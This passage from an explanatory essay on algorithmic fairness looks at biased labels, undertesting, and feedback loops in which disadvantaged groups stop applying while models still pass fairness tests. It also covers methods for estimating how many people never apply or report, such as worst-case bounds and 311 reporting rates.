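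*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes experiments with medical images in which researchers deliberately relabelled a quarter of the sick people in one group as healthy. When a model could not easily identify a person's group from the images, the mislabelling caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. The easier the groups were to distinguish, the more accuracy fell for the mislabelled group. Removing race or sex from a model's inputs may therefore not help if the model can infer it from other data.

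It is still uncertain how common undertesting is. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared emergency visits by Black and White patients at hospitals in Boston and Ann Arbor. In Boston, 69.6 percent of White patients and 60.5 percent of Black patients received a complete blood count, a gap of 9.1 points. Among visits matched on age, sex, main complaint and urgency, the gap was only 1.7 points. But a larger share of Black patients (19.3 percent) than White patients (17.2 percent) received a troponin test, which checks for heart damage.

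These gaps are much smaller than those in the infection example. But the matched sample included only about half of the Boston visits by Black patients, and the study couldn't establish which patients needed a test. The study also didn't cover people who never reached the emergency department.

Undertesting can be more severe between groups that fairness audits rarely compare. In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that the odds of receiving a urine test for kidney disease in a six-month period were about ten times as high for British patients with diabetes as for those without it. Kidney disease is therefore more likely to go unnoticed in people without diabetes.

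Their correction uses the stage at which doctors find a disease. If doctors tend to find one group's cases at an advanced stage, they are probably missing earlier cases in that group. The method estimates these missed cases from each patient's test history, then predicts how many diagnoses doctors would make if they tested everyone as often as they test people with diabetes. Without the correction, the number of such diagnoses among people without diabetes was 55 percent higher than the model predicted. With it, the difference was 1 percent.

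The method also worked well in simulations, where the researchers knew who was ill. For the real patients, the number of undetected cases is an estimate that depends on several assumptions, including that doctors find advanced disease equally often in both groups.

### Missing family histories

A distorted feature can mislead a model even when the label is reasonably accurate. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied colorectal cancer, for which family history is a known risk factor. A patient's record may show no family history because no relative had the disease, because the patient doesn't know, or because nobody asked.

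The data came from 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, most of them recruited through community health centres. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history of the cancer (5.9 percent against 8.4 percent) and more likely to say they didn't know (7.2 percent against 4.4 percent). Yet slightly more of them developed the cancer within ten years (1.5 percent against 1.3 percent). A reported family history was associated with 74 percent higher odds of the cancer among White participants, but with no increase among Black participants.

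A model that ignored race gave family history the same weight for everyone. It underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White ones. When the researchers let the model use race and weight family history differently for each group, its predictions matched actual cancer rates better. Black participants then made up 74.4 percent of the half with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1 percent. The model's ability to rank Black participants by risk barely improved, because the adjustment can't recover a missing family history.

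Zink and colleagues had no independent record of participants' relatives, so they inferred the poor data quality from these patterns. The results held when they accounted for income, education and insurance, and when they defined family history or cancer differently.

Adjusting for race can also do harm. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a formula that raised estimates of kidney function by about 16 percent for Black patients, on the assumption that they had more muscle. The formula made their kidneys look healthier than they were, which delayed diagnoses and access to transplants. Zink and colleagues themselves warn that an adjustment may not help if the label is biased. If a model predicts costs and poor access has lowered Black patients' costs, adding race as an input may only help the model predict that they will receive less care.

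### What each criterion misses

The right remedy therefore depends on which part of the record is wrong, which can be hard to determine. *KAISEN* (2026) tests a diagnostic meant to distinguish label errors from disparities caused by the model. It was right in all 144 cases where only one problem was present. When both were present, it identified only the model as the problem in 21 of 48 cases and only the labels in the other 27.

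The table applies the criteria to three invented cases. The first is the earlier bank example, in which applicants resemble the people who stay away. The other two are the versions of the university example, one with distorted features and one with distorted labels. Demographic parity detects the problem in both university cases only because the two groups are equally qualified, which wasn't true of the patients in the health-cost study.

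| Measure | People never apply | Features are distorted, labels are correct | Labels are distorted too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, among applicants | Misses | Detects | Detects |
| Equal opportunity, among applicants | Misses | Detects | Misses |
| Equalized odds, among applicants | Misses | Detects | Misses |
| Predictive parity | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Exclusion gap, using recorded labels | Detects | Detects | Misses |

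## When the gap grows and when it closes

In the first bank example, the exclusion gap widened because the bank closed branches and put the money into an app. Without a change like that, a gap may stay the same for years, or close as people hear that applying is worth the trouble. It can also widen under the same rules if what happens to this year's applicants affects who applies next year.

### Why fewer people may apply next time

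An applicant who fails may not try again, and her neighbours may conclude that they would fail too. People also try less hard when they expect to gain less from success. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection*, modelled a contest between two groups of equal ability, in which the best performers win the places. One group expects to gain less from a place, perhaps because employers will pay its members less afterwards. Its members rationally put in less effort and win fewer places, although the selection rule treats everyone alike. Celis and colleagues add that in credit or housing, disadvantaged people may value success more than others do, because they have fewer alternatives.

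People also hear about programs from friends and relatives who have used them. In a neighbourhood where few people have received a benefit, few can explain the form or confirm that the money arrives.

A model that learns from its users tends to predict less well for a group that supplies little data. If poor predictions drive members of that group away, the next version of the model has even less data about them. Naggita and Aguma's retraining loop is similar, except that people stay in the data with weakened records.

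Finally, trying again is harder for some people than for others. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that tells one refused applicant to earn $500 more a month and another to stay in steady work for 24 more months. Even identical advice, such as retaking a test, is harder to follow for someone who can't afford a tutor. The paper defines a group's "social burden" as the share of qualified applicants whom the model wrongly refuses, multiplied by the average effort those people need to get the decision reversed. Equal opportunity makes that share equal across groups but does nothing about differences in effort.

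Suppose 100 qualified people from each group apply to a bank, which approves 75 from each. Of the 25 refused in each group, 20 in group 1 can afford to apply again, but only 4 in group 2 can. The bank approves three quarters of those who reapply, which adds 15 people from group 1 and 3 from group 2. It has now approved 90 of the 100 people in group 1 and 78 of the 100 in group 2. Yet an auditor who pools all the applications finds a true positive rate of 75 percent in both groups (90 out of 120 and 78 out of 104).

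### A model of participation

A small model shows when effects like these make a gap grow. Suppose a city offers a heating grant for which people have to apply afresh each year. Everyone in two groups of residents qualifies, and the city accepts half of the applicants from each group. If a is the share of a group that applies this year, the share that applies next year is

(1 − d)a + 0.4 × 0.5 × a(1 − a)

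The first part counts the people who keep applying. The drop-out rate d is the share of this year's applicants who give up, which is higher where the access barriers are higher. The second part counts the people who start applying. The city accepts 0.5a of the group, and each accepted person recommends the grant to an average of 0.4 others in the group. A share 1 − a of those others aren't applying yet, and they now start. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

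At the start, 60 percent of group 1 and 40 percent of group 2 apply. Group 1 has a drop-out rate of 5 percent. The table shows group 2 with a drop-out rate of 25 percent, and then with the same 5 percent as group 1.

| Year | Group 1 applies | Group 2 applies (d = 0.25) | Exclusion gap | Group 2 applies (d = 0.05) | Exclusion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0% | 40.0% | 10.0 points | 40.0% | 10.0 points |
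| 1 | 61.8% | 34.8% | 13.5 points | 42.8% | 9.5 points |
| 2 | 63.4% | 30.6% | 16.4 points | 45.6% | 8.9 points |
| 10 | 71.4% | 14.0% | 28.7 points | 63.2% | 4.1 points |
| Long run | 75% | 0% | 37.5 points | 75% | 0 points |

The city satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity every year in both versions because it accepts half of each group's applicants. The gap almost triples in ten years when group 2 faces higher barriers, but it closes when the barriers are equal, even though group 2 starts well behind.

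Participation settles when as many people start as drop out, which happens when d = 0.2 × (1 − a). With a drop-out rate of 5 percent, participation settles at 75 percent. With a drop-out rate above 20 percent, recommendations always bring in fewer people than drop out, so participation falls towards zero.

The gap can also widen when participation rises in both groups. If group 2's drop-out rate were 10 percent, its participation would rise from 40 to 50 percent. Group 1's would rise more, to 75 percent, and the exclusion gap would grow from 10 points to 12.5. A city that tracked only group 2's participation would see an improvement and miss the growing gap.

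The city could offset the barrier through its decisions, but only by failing its fairness test. If it accepted every applicant from group 2, that group would produce twice as many recommendations, and its participation would settle at 37.5 percent even with a drop-out rate of 25 percent. The service rate would then be 37.5 percent in both groups, but the selection rates would be 50 percent for group 1 and 100 percent for group 2.

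Lowering the barrier lets group 2 recover only while some of its members still apply. Once nobody applies, a lower drop-out rate has no effect in this model, because nobody is left to recommend the grant. This is an exaggeration, since people also have friends outside their own group and could hear about the grant from them.

### Group retention

In the heating example, the drop-out rate is fixed. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, let it depend on how the model treats people. If N members of a group use a system now, the number next time is

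N × π + β

where π is the retention rate (the share who stay) and β is the number of newcomers, which they assume is constant. The group's size settles at β ÷ (1 − π). If two groups each gain 100 newcomers a month, and the system keeps 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other, they settle at 1,000 and 500 members.

In each round, the decision maker chooses score thresholds that minimize the average error among current users while satisfying a fairness criterion. The larger group counts for more in that average, so the thresholds shift to suit it. If more of the larger group stays and more of the smaller group leaves, the next thresholds suit the larger group even better. Zhang and colleagues call this the monotonicity condition. They prove that under this condition, if the groups' starting sizes are in the same ratio as their numbers of newcomers and the groups are growing, any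 shift in their relative size continues in the same direction.

They then show that common fairness criteria don't prevent this. When people leave because of the model's errors, the condition holds under demographic parity, equal false positive rates and a single threshold for everyone. They call equal false positive rates "equal opportunity" and say the analysis for true positive rates is essentially the same. These proofs assume that the model uses a single score and that each group's scores stay the same over time. If the decisions also slowly change people's scores, or the mix of qualified and unqualified people who stay, the imbalance can grow faster.

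A fairness criterion protects participation only if it equalizes whatever makes people leave. Equal error rates, for example, would keep the groups in proportion if errors drive people away. The earlier bank, with 200 applicants from each group, satisfied equalized odds but misjudged 20 percent of group 1's applicants and 15 percent of group 2's. It refused 50 percent of group 1's applicants and 75 percent of group 2's. Group 1 will therefore shrink faster if mistakes drive people away, but group 2 will shrink faster if refusals do.

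In simulations with invented data, every criterion except equal error rates left a system made up mostly of one group, even when the other group had more newcomers. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on real income data, but that dataset doesn't record who stayed or left, so they assumed a retention rule. They acknowledge that a decision maker rarely knows the true one. Keeping groups in proportion is a modest goal, since both could shrink together.

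### Repeated loss minimization

A group can also shrink when nobody has imposed a fairness criterion and the two groups start out equal. Developers usually train a model to minimize its average loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) studied what happens when a developer repeatedly trains a model this way on the remaining users, and people are more likely to leave when their group's loss is high.

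In one of their examples, half the users want a setting of −1 and half want +1, but everyone must get the same setting. A user's loss is the squared distance from the setting they want. When the groups are equal in size, a setting of 0 gives the lowest average loss, and every user has a loss of 1. Suppose the share of each group that stays is e^(−loss), which is 37 percent at a loss of 1, and newcomers, half from each group, replace those who leave. If one group happens to reach 51 percent of users, the setting moves slightly towards what that group wants. That group then keeps a larger share of its members than the other does, and makes up about 51.1 percent of users in the next round. Eventually the system serves only one group.

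Whether an equal start is stable depends on how much a shift in the mix of users changes each group's loss and how strongly people react to that loss. In the example, Hashimoto and colleagues calculate a value of 4 for the effect of the shift. The strength of people's reactions sets a limit of about 3.4 on that value, so the equal start is unstable. If people reacted less strongly, the limit would be higher and the equal start could be stable.

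The same thing happened in a simulated classification task with 1,000 newcomers from each group in every round. At first the model had similarly high accuracy for both groups, but random fluctuations gave one group an advantage, and after 500 rounds the other had almost disappeared from the data.

Hashimoto and colleagues then ran a test with real users. They trained text-prediction models on collections of tweets with different shares of African-American English, had 1,000 online workers use them to retype tweets, and asked each worker whether they would keep using the system. A training method that gives extra weight to the worst predictions raised the median retention rate for African-American English from 0.7 to 0.85. The researchers assigned workers to a dialect whether or not they spoke it, and measured stated intentions rather than actual continued use. They also simulated the later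 rounds because a live experiment would have cost too much. They consider the method unsuitable for loans or admissions.

Data from a commercial music platform support part of this account. In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed about 410 million interactions between users and items. They found that listeners with niche tastes left disproportionately often, and that leaving was closely correlated with how well the recommendations matched people's preferences. The correlation doesn't rule out other reasons for leaving, such as a catalogue with little of the music these listeners like.

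Shashidhar and colleagues also worked out when both kinds of listener stay. In their model, niche listeners can disappear completely if the two kinds look alike to the recommender and the majority's share is above a certain threshold. If the two look different enough, the recommender can serve both, and both stay. Even similar-looking groups can both stay if neither is too dominant, so being small doesn't by itself make a group shrink.

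An auditor can often detect this kind of decline early by comparing error rates across groups, because the predictions for the shrinking group get worse. In the heating example, by contrast, the people who still apply get the same treatment every year.

### Applying only when it seems worthwhile

People may also decide in advance, from what they know about the model. In *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection*, an employer screens applicants with a model and then gives those who pass a trial period, which reveals whether they are qualified. A job is worth 1 to a candidate, and the trial costs her c. The employer publishes each group's precision, which is the share of people passing the screen who are qualified (the quantity that predictive parity compares). A candidate who knows only her group's figures expects to gain

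Pr(pass the screen) × (precision − c)

She applies only if her group's precision is at least c. Everyone in her group makes the same calculation, so either the whole group applies or no one in it does.

Applicants lose nothing by failing the screen in this model, so a stricter screen can attract applicants by raising precision. This fits people who worry about wasting weeks on a trial better than it fits someone who stays away because she expects the bank to refuse her.

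Suppose the employer trains its model to be as accurate as possible on the people who will apply, and anticipates how they will react to it. Proposition 5 covers models that can treat each group differently. If the share of qualified people is below c in every group, the most accurate model leaves only one group applying, the one whose members are easiest to predict. The employer can have the model reject everyone from the other groups, who then don't apply, so mistakes about them don't count against the model. If the share is c or more in some groups, at most one of the groups below c applies.

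One limit on this power is demographic parity among all candidates, whether or not they apply. Under this constraint, Proposition 6 states that if one group applies, every group with a higher share of qualified people applies too. The employer can no longer choose which group to favour, but groups with a lower share of qualified people may still not apply.

For example, take two equally large groups in which 40 percent and 20 percent of people are qualified. The screen passes 25 percent of each group. Of those who pass, 80 percent are qualified in the first group and 40 percent in the second. If the trial costs 0.5, only the first group applies, so no qualified person from the second group gets a job. The screen still satisfies demographic parity among all candidates, and it satisfies equal opportunity because half of the qualified people in each group would pass.

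Proposition 6 depends on a formula in which a group's precision is proportional to its share of qualified people. Demographic parity guarantees this only if qualified people in every group also pass at the same rate. Suppose the screen passes 20 percent of each group, but picks at random from the first group and makes no mistakes in the second. If precision is 40 percent in the first group and 100 percent in the second, then at a cost of 0.5 only the second group applies, although a smaller share of its members are qualified.

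The experiments used real income data with four racial groups and a bank dataset with ten occupational groups. The researchers simulated the decisions about whether to apply. The table gives the number of groups that applied, averaged over ten random splits of the data.

| How the employer trains its model | Incomes, c = 0.7 | Incomes, c = 0.8 | Bank, c = 0.7 | Bank, c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
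| Ignores who will apply | 3.0 of 4 | 0.1 of 4 | 5.4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Anticipates who will apply | 1.1 of 4 | 1.0 of 4 | 1.8 of 10 | 1.1 of 10 |
| Anticipates, without using the group | 2.5 of 4 | 1.0 of 4 | 6.7 of 10 | 1.5 of 10 |
| Anticipates, with demographic parity | 0.6 of 4 | 0.4 of 4 | 0.9 of 10 | 1.3 of 10 |

An average below 1 means that in some splits no group applied. On the income data with c = 0.7, anticipating who would apply raised accuracy among applicants from 85.2 to 91.1 percent, while the average number of groups applying fell from 3.0 to 1.1. The employer would see the higher accuracy but couldn't tell from it that most of the groups had stopped applying. Adding demographic parity increased the number of groups applying in only one of the four settings.

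### Long-run fairness

According to *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), a central finding of recent research on how fair decisions add up over time is that imposing fairness in every round may not produce fairness over the whole period, and can even harm the disadvantaged group. Zhang and colleagues describe one way this can happen in lending. To equalize true positive rates, a lender may approve riskier applicants from the group with lower scores. More of these borrowers then default, which lowers their scores and leaves the group further behind.

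The lending simulator in *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the argument about hidden exclusion. It uses real income data to create 12,000 simulated men and 12,000 simulated women, with the men starting out wealthier. Borrowers who repay gain wealth. Groups apply more often when they are wealthier and when the lender has recently approved more of their members.

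One simulated lender learned to maximize profit with a penalty for unequal true positive rates. It soon met its target, and the difference in approval rates fell to 0.01. But men eventually filed about four times as many applications as women and received four times as many loans per person. The share of all women who received a loan in a given period peaked early at about 5 to 7 percent, then fell to 1.8 percent, while the men's share kept rising. As Palit and colleagues explain, the lender kept its true positive rates equal on a shrinking pool of applicants.

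A second lender was instead penalised for the gap in average wealth between men and women. That gap ended at 47, compared with 1,087 under the first lender, and almost everyone received a loan at some point. The second lender earned about two thirds as much as one whose only objective was profit. The wealth gap kept reopening, so the lender had to keep correcting it. These results depend on the assumption that approvals lead to more applications, which the researchers built into the simulator rather than estimating from borrowers' behaviour.

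Other models explain why some gaps close. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2025) models two identical groups competing for college places over many generations. The college always prefers better-qualified people, and its decisions satisfy equalized odds. Luck still puts one group ahead from time to time, especially when the groups are small. If college helps members of both groups equally, the lead eventually fades, though more slowly when college makes a bigger difference. If the leading group gains even a slight extra advantage, such as better contacts, its lead can become permanent.

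The heating example works the same way. With equal drop-out rates, the gap closed because accepted applicants in both groups were equally likely to make a recommendation. Suppose each person accepted from group 2 reached an average of only 0.2 others instead of 0.4. Group 2's participation would settle at 50 percent, compared with 75 percent for group 1, even with the same low drop-out rate. Removing the original barrier might not be enough to close the gap if the groups' networks differ.

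Deliberate investment could also help. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) use a simplified selection model to show that simple investment policies can eliminate long-term disparities with little loss to the decision maker.

### A gap that closed

On the ridesharing platform BlaBlaCar, the earnings gap between minority and non-minority drivers fades as drivers collect reviews. Drivers in France offer seats on long trips, and passengers choose among them after seeing each driver's name, photo and reviews. Lambin and Palikot (2026), in *Fighting discrimination with reputation*, found that new drivers from ethnic minorities earned 11.6 percent less than similar non-minority drivers. Beyond 20 reviews, the difference was small and no longer statistically significant.

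A railway strike in 2018 helped Lambin and Palikot test whether reviews themselves raised drivers' revenue. Demand for rides jumped on strike days, so drivers who happened to be on the road collected reviews faster. Their later revenue rose, and the gain was 61 percent larger for minority drivers. Using a model fitted to the data, they estimate that passengers expected a new minority driver to deserve a rating of 3.06 out of 5, but passengers who took the ride gave an average of 4.92.

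The gap could close because minority drivers were able to get a first ride and because each ride produced information that corrected passengers' beliefs. Getting started still cost them money, since they set their first prices 7.2 percent below the most profitable level for that trip, compared with 4.7 percent for other new drivers. A refused loan applicant has no similar way to prove the bank wrong. The BlaBlaCar data include only drivers who had listed a ride, so they can't be used to estimate how many people expected discrimination and never signed up.

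### Which steps researchers have observed

The evidence is much better for some parts of the feedback loop than for others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Higher barriers make people give up | Observed by Deshpande and Li after US office closings, and by Wu and Meyer in Indiana |
| Participation stays low after the barrier has gone | Observed by Wu and Meyer in Indiana's Medicaid enrolment |
| People leave more often when a system serves them poorly | A correlation in the music data of Shashidhar and colleagues |
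| Good experiences reduce a gap | Observed by Lambin and Palikot among drivers who had already joined |
| Predictions get worse as a group leaves | Simulated by Hashimoto and colleagues, using survey answers |
| Whole groups stay away because of published precision | Simulated in *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* |
| A model keeps passing its fairness test while the participation gap grows | Simulated by Palit and colleagues |

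There seems to be no published study of a working system that passed the same fairness test year after year while its own decisions drove one group away. Such a study would be difficult because it would need several years of application data for each group and an estimate of how many qualified people each group contained. Even if one group's applications fell every year, the researchers would still have to work out whether refusals had discouraged people or something else had changed, such as a rival lender opening nearby.

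## How to count the people who never appear

A bank's own records don't show how many qualified people never applied, but they limit the range of possible service rates for each group. Outside information can narrow those ranges, sometimes enough to show which group is worse served.

### What applicant data can establish

In the first bank example, 400 of the 1,000 people in group 2 applied. Of those, 200 would repay, and the bank approved 150 of the 200. The other 600 people are absentees, and the bank doesn't know how many of them would repay. If none would, the group's service rate is 150 out of 200, or 75 percent. If all would, it is 150 out of 800, or about 19 percent.

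In group 1, 800 people applied, 400 of them would repay, and the bank approved 300 of the 400. With only 200 absentees, the service rate lies between 75 percent (300 out of 400) and 50 percent (300 out of 600). In general, if a bank serves S of its Q qualified applicants, and a share q of the N absentees are qualified, the service rate is

S ÷ (Q + q × N)

The two ranges overlap, so applicant data alone can't show which group is worse served. The gap could be as large as 56 points in group 1's favour or 25 points in group 2's, but the latter would require every absentee in group 1 to be qualified and none in group 2. With these numbers, group 2 is worse served unless absentees in group 1 are at least six times as likely to be qualified as those in group 2. An auditor could therefore be fairly sure which group is worse served without knowing by how much.

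With selective labels, the range is even wider. The bank would know only that it approved 170 people from group 2 and that 150 of them repaid, so the group's service rate could be anywhere from 15 to 100 percent.

Statisticians call such limits worst-case bounds. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried them on surveys with missing data in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often very conservative. The economist Charles Manski later applied the idea to causal questions.

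In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) showed how much one modest assumption about untested people can narrow an estimate. By April 6, 2020, only about 0.5 percent of people in Illinois had taken a test, so the results alone put almost no limits on the infection rate. Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, which was plausible because people usually needed symptoms or a known contact to get a test. They also assumed that 10 to 40 percent of negative results were wrong. Under these assumptions, the infection rate was between 0.1 and 52 percent.

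Even a range that wide can be useful. In Italy, the same method implied that at most 8.6 percent of infected people had died, compared with 12.5 percent of confirmed cases.

The equivalent assumption for the bank is that absentees are no more likely to be qualified than applicants, half of whom would repay. The table compares this assumption with making no assumption and with using a hypothetical survey to estimate directly the share of absentees who are qualified.

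| What the auditor knows about absentees | Service rate, group 1 | Service rate, group 2 | Exclusion gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% to 75% | 19% to 75% | −25 to 56 points |
| At most half in each group are qualified | 60% to 75% | 30% to 75% | −15 to 45 points |
| Between 40% and 60% in each group are qualified | 58% to 63% | 27% to 34% | 24 to 36 points |
| Exactly half in each group are qualified | 60% | 30% | 30 points |

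The assumption in the second row can be wrong, as it seems to have been after the US Social Security offices closed. The survey in the third row is more helpful because it gives both a lower and an upper limit on the number of qualified absentees.

Missing people can also make an ordinary fairness test uninformative. Fawkes and colleagues calculated how far several fairness measures could be from their true values when some data are missing or wrong. They tested a model trained to satisfy equalized odds on income data, allowing for 5 percent of people to be missing and 5 percent of labels to be wrong. In the worst case, the true violation of equalized odds could be as large as the measure allows. Demographic parity was less sensitive because it doesn't depend on labels. Fawkes and colleagues advise analysts to start with few assumptions and add stronger ones later, so they can see which assumption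 produces a result.

### Where outside estimates come from

The simplest approach is to divide the number of people served by the number who qualify, taken from a census or survey. This works best for public benefits, because the law defines who is eligible and surveys can collect data on income and household size. The share of eligible elderly Americans who receive SNAP is a service rate of this kind. Lending is harder because no survey can record whether someone would have repaid a loan they never had, so an analyst has to rely on substitutes such as income.

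A benchmark also has to cover the right people, and the labour force figures for Barcelona did so only roughly. Standard audit advice may not help here. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) advises auditors to define the target population first, but describes it as typically the people who will be subject to the model's predictions, such as loan applicants in a lender's area. That definition leaves out people who never apply.

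Surveys also miss people. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) explains that survey designers usually weight the answers as if people who didn't respond were just like those who did, an assumption it describes as implausible for voluntary surveys. Someone who can't cope with a bank's form may not fill in a questionnaire either. If so, the survey will underestimate the number of qualified people who never apply.

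Linked administrative records can identify some of these people without a survey. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo used Medicaid records to find elderly Pennsylvanians who were probably eligible for SNAP but not enrolled. This method assumes that the records match correctly and that people who qualify for one program usually qualify for the other. It misses anyone who is enrolled in neither program.

Even an incomplete match can show which group is worse served. Suppose rent records show that 180 of group 2's absentees have paid on time for years, and the bank accepts this as proof that they would repay a loan. Group 2 then has at least 380 qualified people, so its service rate is at most 39 percent. Group 1's rate is at least 50 percent, so the auditor can conclude that group 2 is worse served without assuming anything about its other 420 absentees.

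Reweighting uses applicants to represent the people who did not apply. In the example of strong and modest files, group 2 had 150 qualified applicants with strong files and 50 with modest ones, but its target population had 250 qualified people with each kind of file. An analyst who knew these totals would count each qualified applicant with a strong file as 1.67 people and each one with a modest file as 5. The bank approved all of the strong files and half of the modest ones, so the weighted true positive rate is 75 percent, compared with 87.5 percent among applicants.

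The weighted figure corrects the kind of error that Kallus and Zhou's theorem describes, but it isn't the service rate, which was 35 percent. Reporting the weighted figure as a measure of access would greatly overstate how many people the bank reaches.

Reweighting is valid only if the data are missing at random, which an analyst can't check with applicant data. With large weights, one unusual applicant could also change the result noticeably. If only five people with modest files had applied, for example, each would stand for 50. If none had applied, reweighting couldn't account for that group.

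Finally, a bank can record people who start an application but don't finish it. Suppose 100 of group 2's absentees began the form and entered enough information for the bank to estimate that 70 of them would repay. The highest possible service rate falls from 75 to 56 percent. The lowest hardly changes, because the other 500 absentees never opened the form. The bank also has to recognize people who start twice or finish at a branch, or it will wrongly count them as absentees.

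### Repeated reports of the same problem

New York City's 311 system receives over 3 million reports a year of problems such as fallen trees, potholes and rats. If the city gets few reports of fallen trees from a neighbourhood, either few trees have fallen or people there don't report them. The city has the same difficulty as the bank, except that its missing cases are unreported problems.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to separate the two explanations without knowing how many trees had fallen. The first report of a tree shows that the problem exists. Any later reports of the same tree, up to the time when the city inspects it, show how quickly people in that area report such problems. The simplest estimate of the reporting rate is

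repeat reports ÷ total days between first report and inspection

Suppose the city observes fallen trees in each of two neighbourhoods for a total of 100 days. It gets 20 repeat reports from the first neighbourhood and 10 from the second, so the rates are 0.2 and 0.1 reports a day. If people report at a steady rate, the average wait for a first report is 1 divided by that rate, or 5 days in the first neighbourhood and 10 days in the second.

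The rate also indicates what share of problems the city never hears about. If a problem disappears by itself after T days, the chance that nobody reports it is e^(−rate × T). For a problem that lasts ten days, this is 14 percent in the first neighbourhood and 37 percent in the second.

The estimate depends on when the analyst stops counting. An analyst who always stopped just before the second report would find no repeat reports. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is valid if the stopping time depends on the reporting rate only through the reports already received. They stopped counting at the first inspection or repair, or after 100 days if neither had happened.

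They applied a more detailed version of the method to about 223,000 requests about New York's street trees from 2017 to 2020. This version accounted for the type of problem, the size and condition of the tree, and an inspector's assessment of the risk. For a hazardous tree in poor condition, the estimated average wait for a first report was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a problem with roots, sewers or pavements, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Differences between smaller areas were larger, with some neighbourhoods reporting three times as fast as others.

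Neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more college graduates and more white residents reported faster. The individual associations were modest. For example, an increase of one standard deviation in the white share of the population went with a reporting rate about 6 percent higher. In over 900,000 requests from Chicago, areas with more Black residents again reported more slowly, but some of the other associations differed.

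Slow reporting added to slow service. For the highest-risk trees, the median time from the start of the problem to its repair was about 2 days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. Measuring only from the first report would have missed part of this difference.

Liu and colleagues tested their estimates on Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit the city on August 4, 2020, so they knew roughly when the trees had fallen. When they sorted the reported problems into 30 groups by predicted delay, the groups' average predicted and actual delays were closely correlated (0.88). For individual problems, the correlation was only 0.20. The method therefore seems reliable for comparing averages but not for predicting when someone will report a particular tree. The test covered only trees reported within ten days, so it couldn't check how many were never reported.

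The method also requires reports to be independent, so the researchers used anonymized caller details to remove repeat calls from the same person. Their main model assumes that about two thirds of the problems could never attract a second report, perhaps because officials had marked the site. They got similar results from a model without this assumption.

The method works for problems that several strangers might notice. Liu and colleagues say that it doesn't easily handle private ones, such as bed bugs in a flat. It would be even harder to use for loans or benefits, because if a qualified person doesn't apply, nobody else applies on her behalf. Those settings still need an outside estimate.

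### What later studies add

In *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023) estimated unreported flooding by relying on the tendency of floods to spread across neighbouring areas. If every area around a neighbourhood reports flooding after a storm, the neighbourhood probably flooded too, even if nobody there called. They used reports from the first hours after Hurricane Ida in 2021 to estimate which of New York City's 2,221 census tracts had flooded. Combining data from three storms, they estimated that the average reporting rate was 24 percent higher for white residents than for Black residents, and 18 percent higher than for Hispanic residents.

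They compared two models, one in which reporting rates vary with an area's demographics and one that assumes the same rate everywhere. The two predicted almost equally well which areas would report flooding in the following days. But if the city had used them to choose 100 unreported areas to inspect, the areas chosen with the first model would together have been closer to the racial and educational mix of all areas without reports. The city could not have identified the fairer model by its accuracy at predicting reports, because those later reports also depended on who called.

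New York inspects streets, parks and some other sites on a schedule, whether or not anyone complains. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) uses these inspections as an outside benchmark. It combines about 9.6 million reports of 139 types of problem with a million inspection results for five of those types, leaving out inspections prompted by complaints. When a model was trained only on reports, its estimates had a correlation of just 0.10 with the inspectors' ratings. Adding inspection results to the training data raised the correlation to 0.53.

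Richer, whiter and more educated neighbourhoods reported more problems than other neighbourhoods in the same condition. The evidence is weaker for the 134 types of problem without inspection data, because the model assumes that people report them in the same way, on average, as the five types with data.

All three studies found more reporting in whiter neighbourhoods. The studies by Liu and colleagues and by Balachandar and colleagues also found more reporting in areas with more renters, but the flooding study found less. The flooding study controlled for several other neighbourhood traits at once, which might explain the difference. Homeowners may also have more reason to report a flood than a damaged street tree.

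In *Scaling the Queue*, Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026) apply this work to software that sorts complaints about New York's buildings. They point out that dividing a city's responses by the number of complaints hides poor service in neighbourhoods that complain less, just as testing only the bank's applicants hides the people who never apply.

Their proposed correction, however, has a serious error. It estimates the reporting rate as 1 minus the share of complaints that are duplicates, so a neighbourhood with many duplicates appears to report too little, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues' reasoning implies. If 60 of a neighbourhood's 100 complaints are duplicates, the city knows of 40 separate problems, but the formula gives an estimate of 250. Using it could direct inspectors towards neighbourhoods that already report the most.

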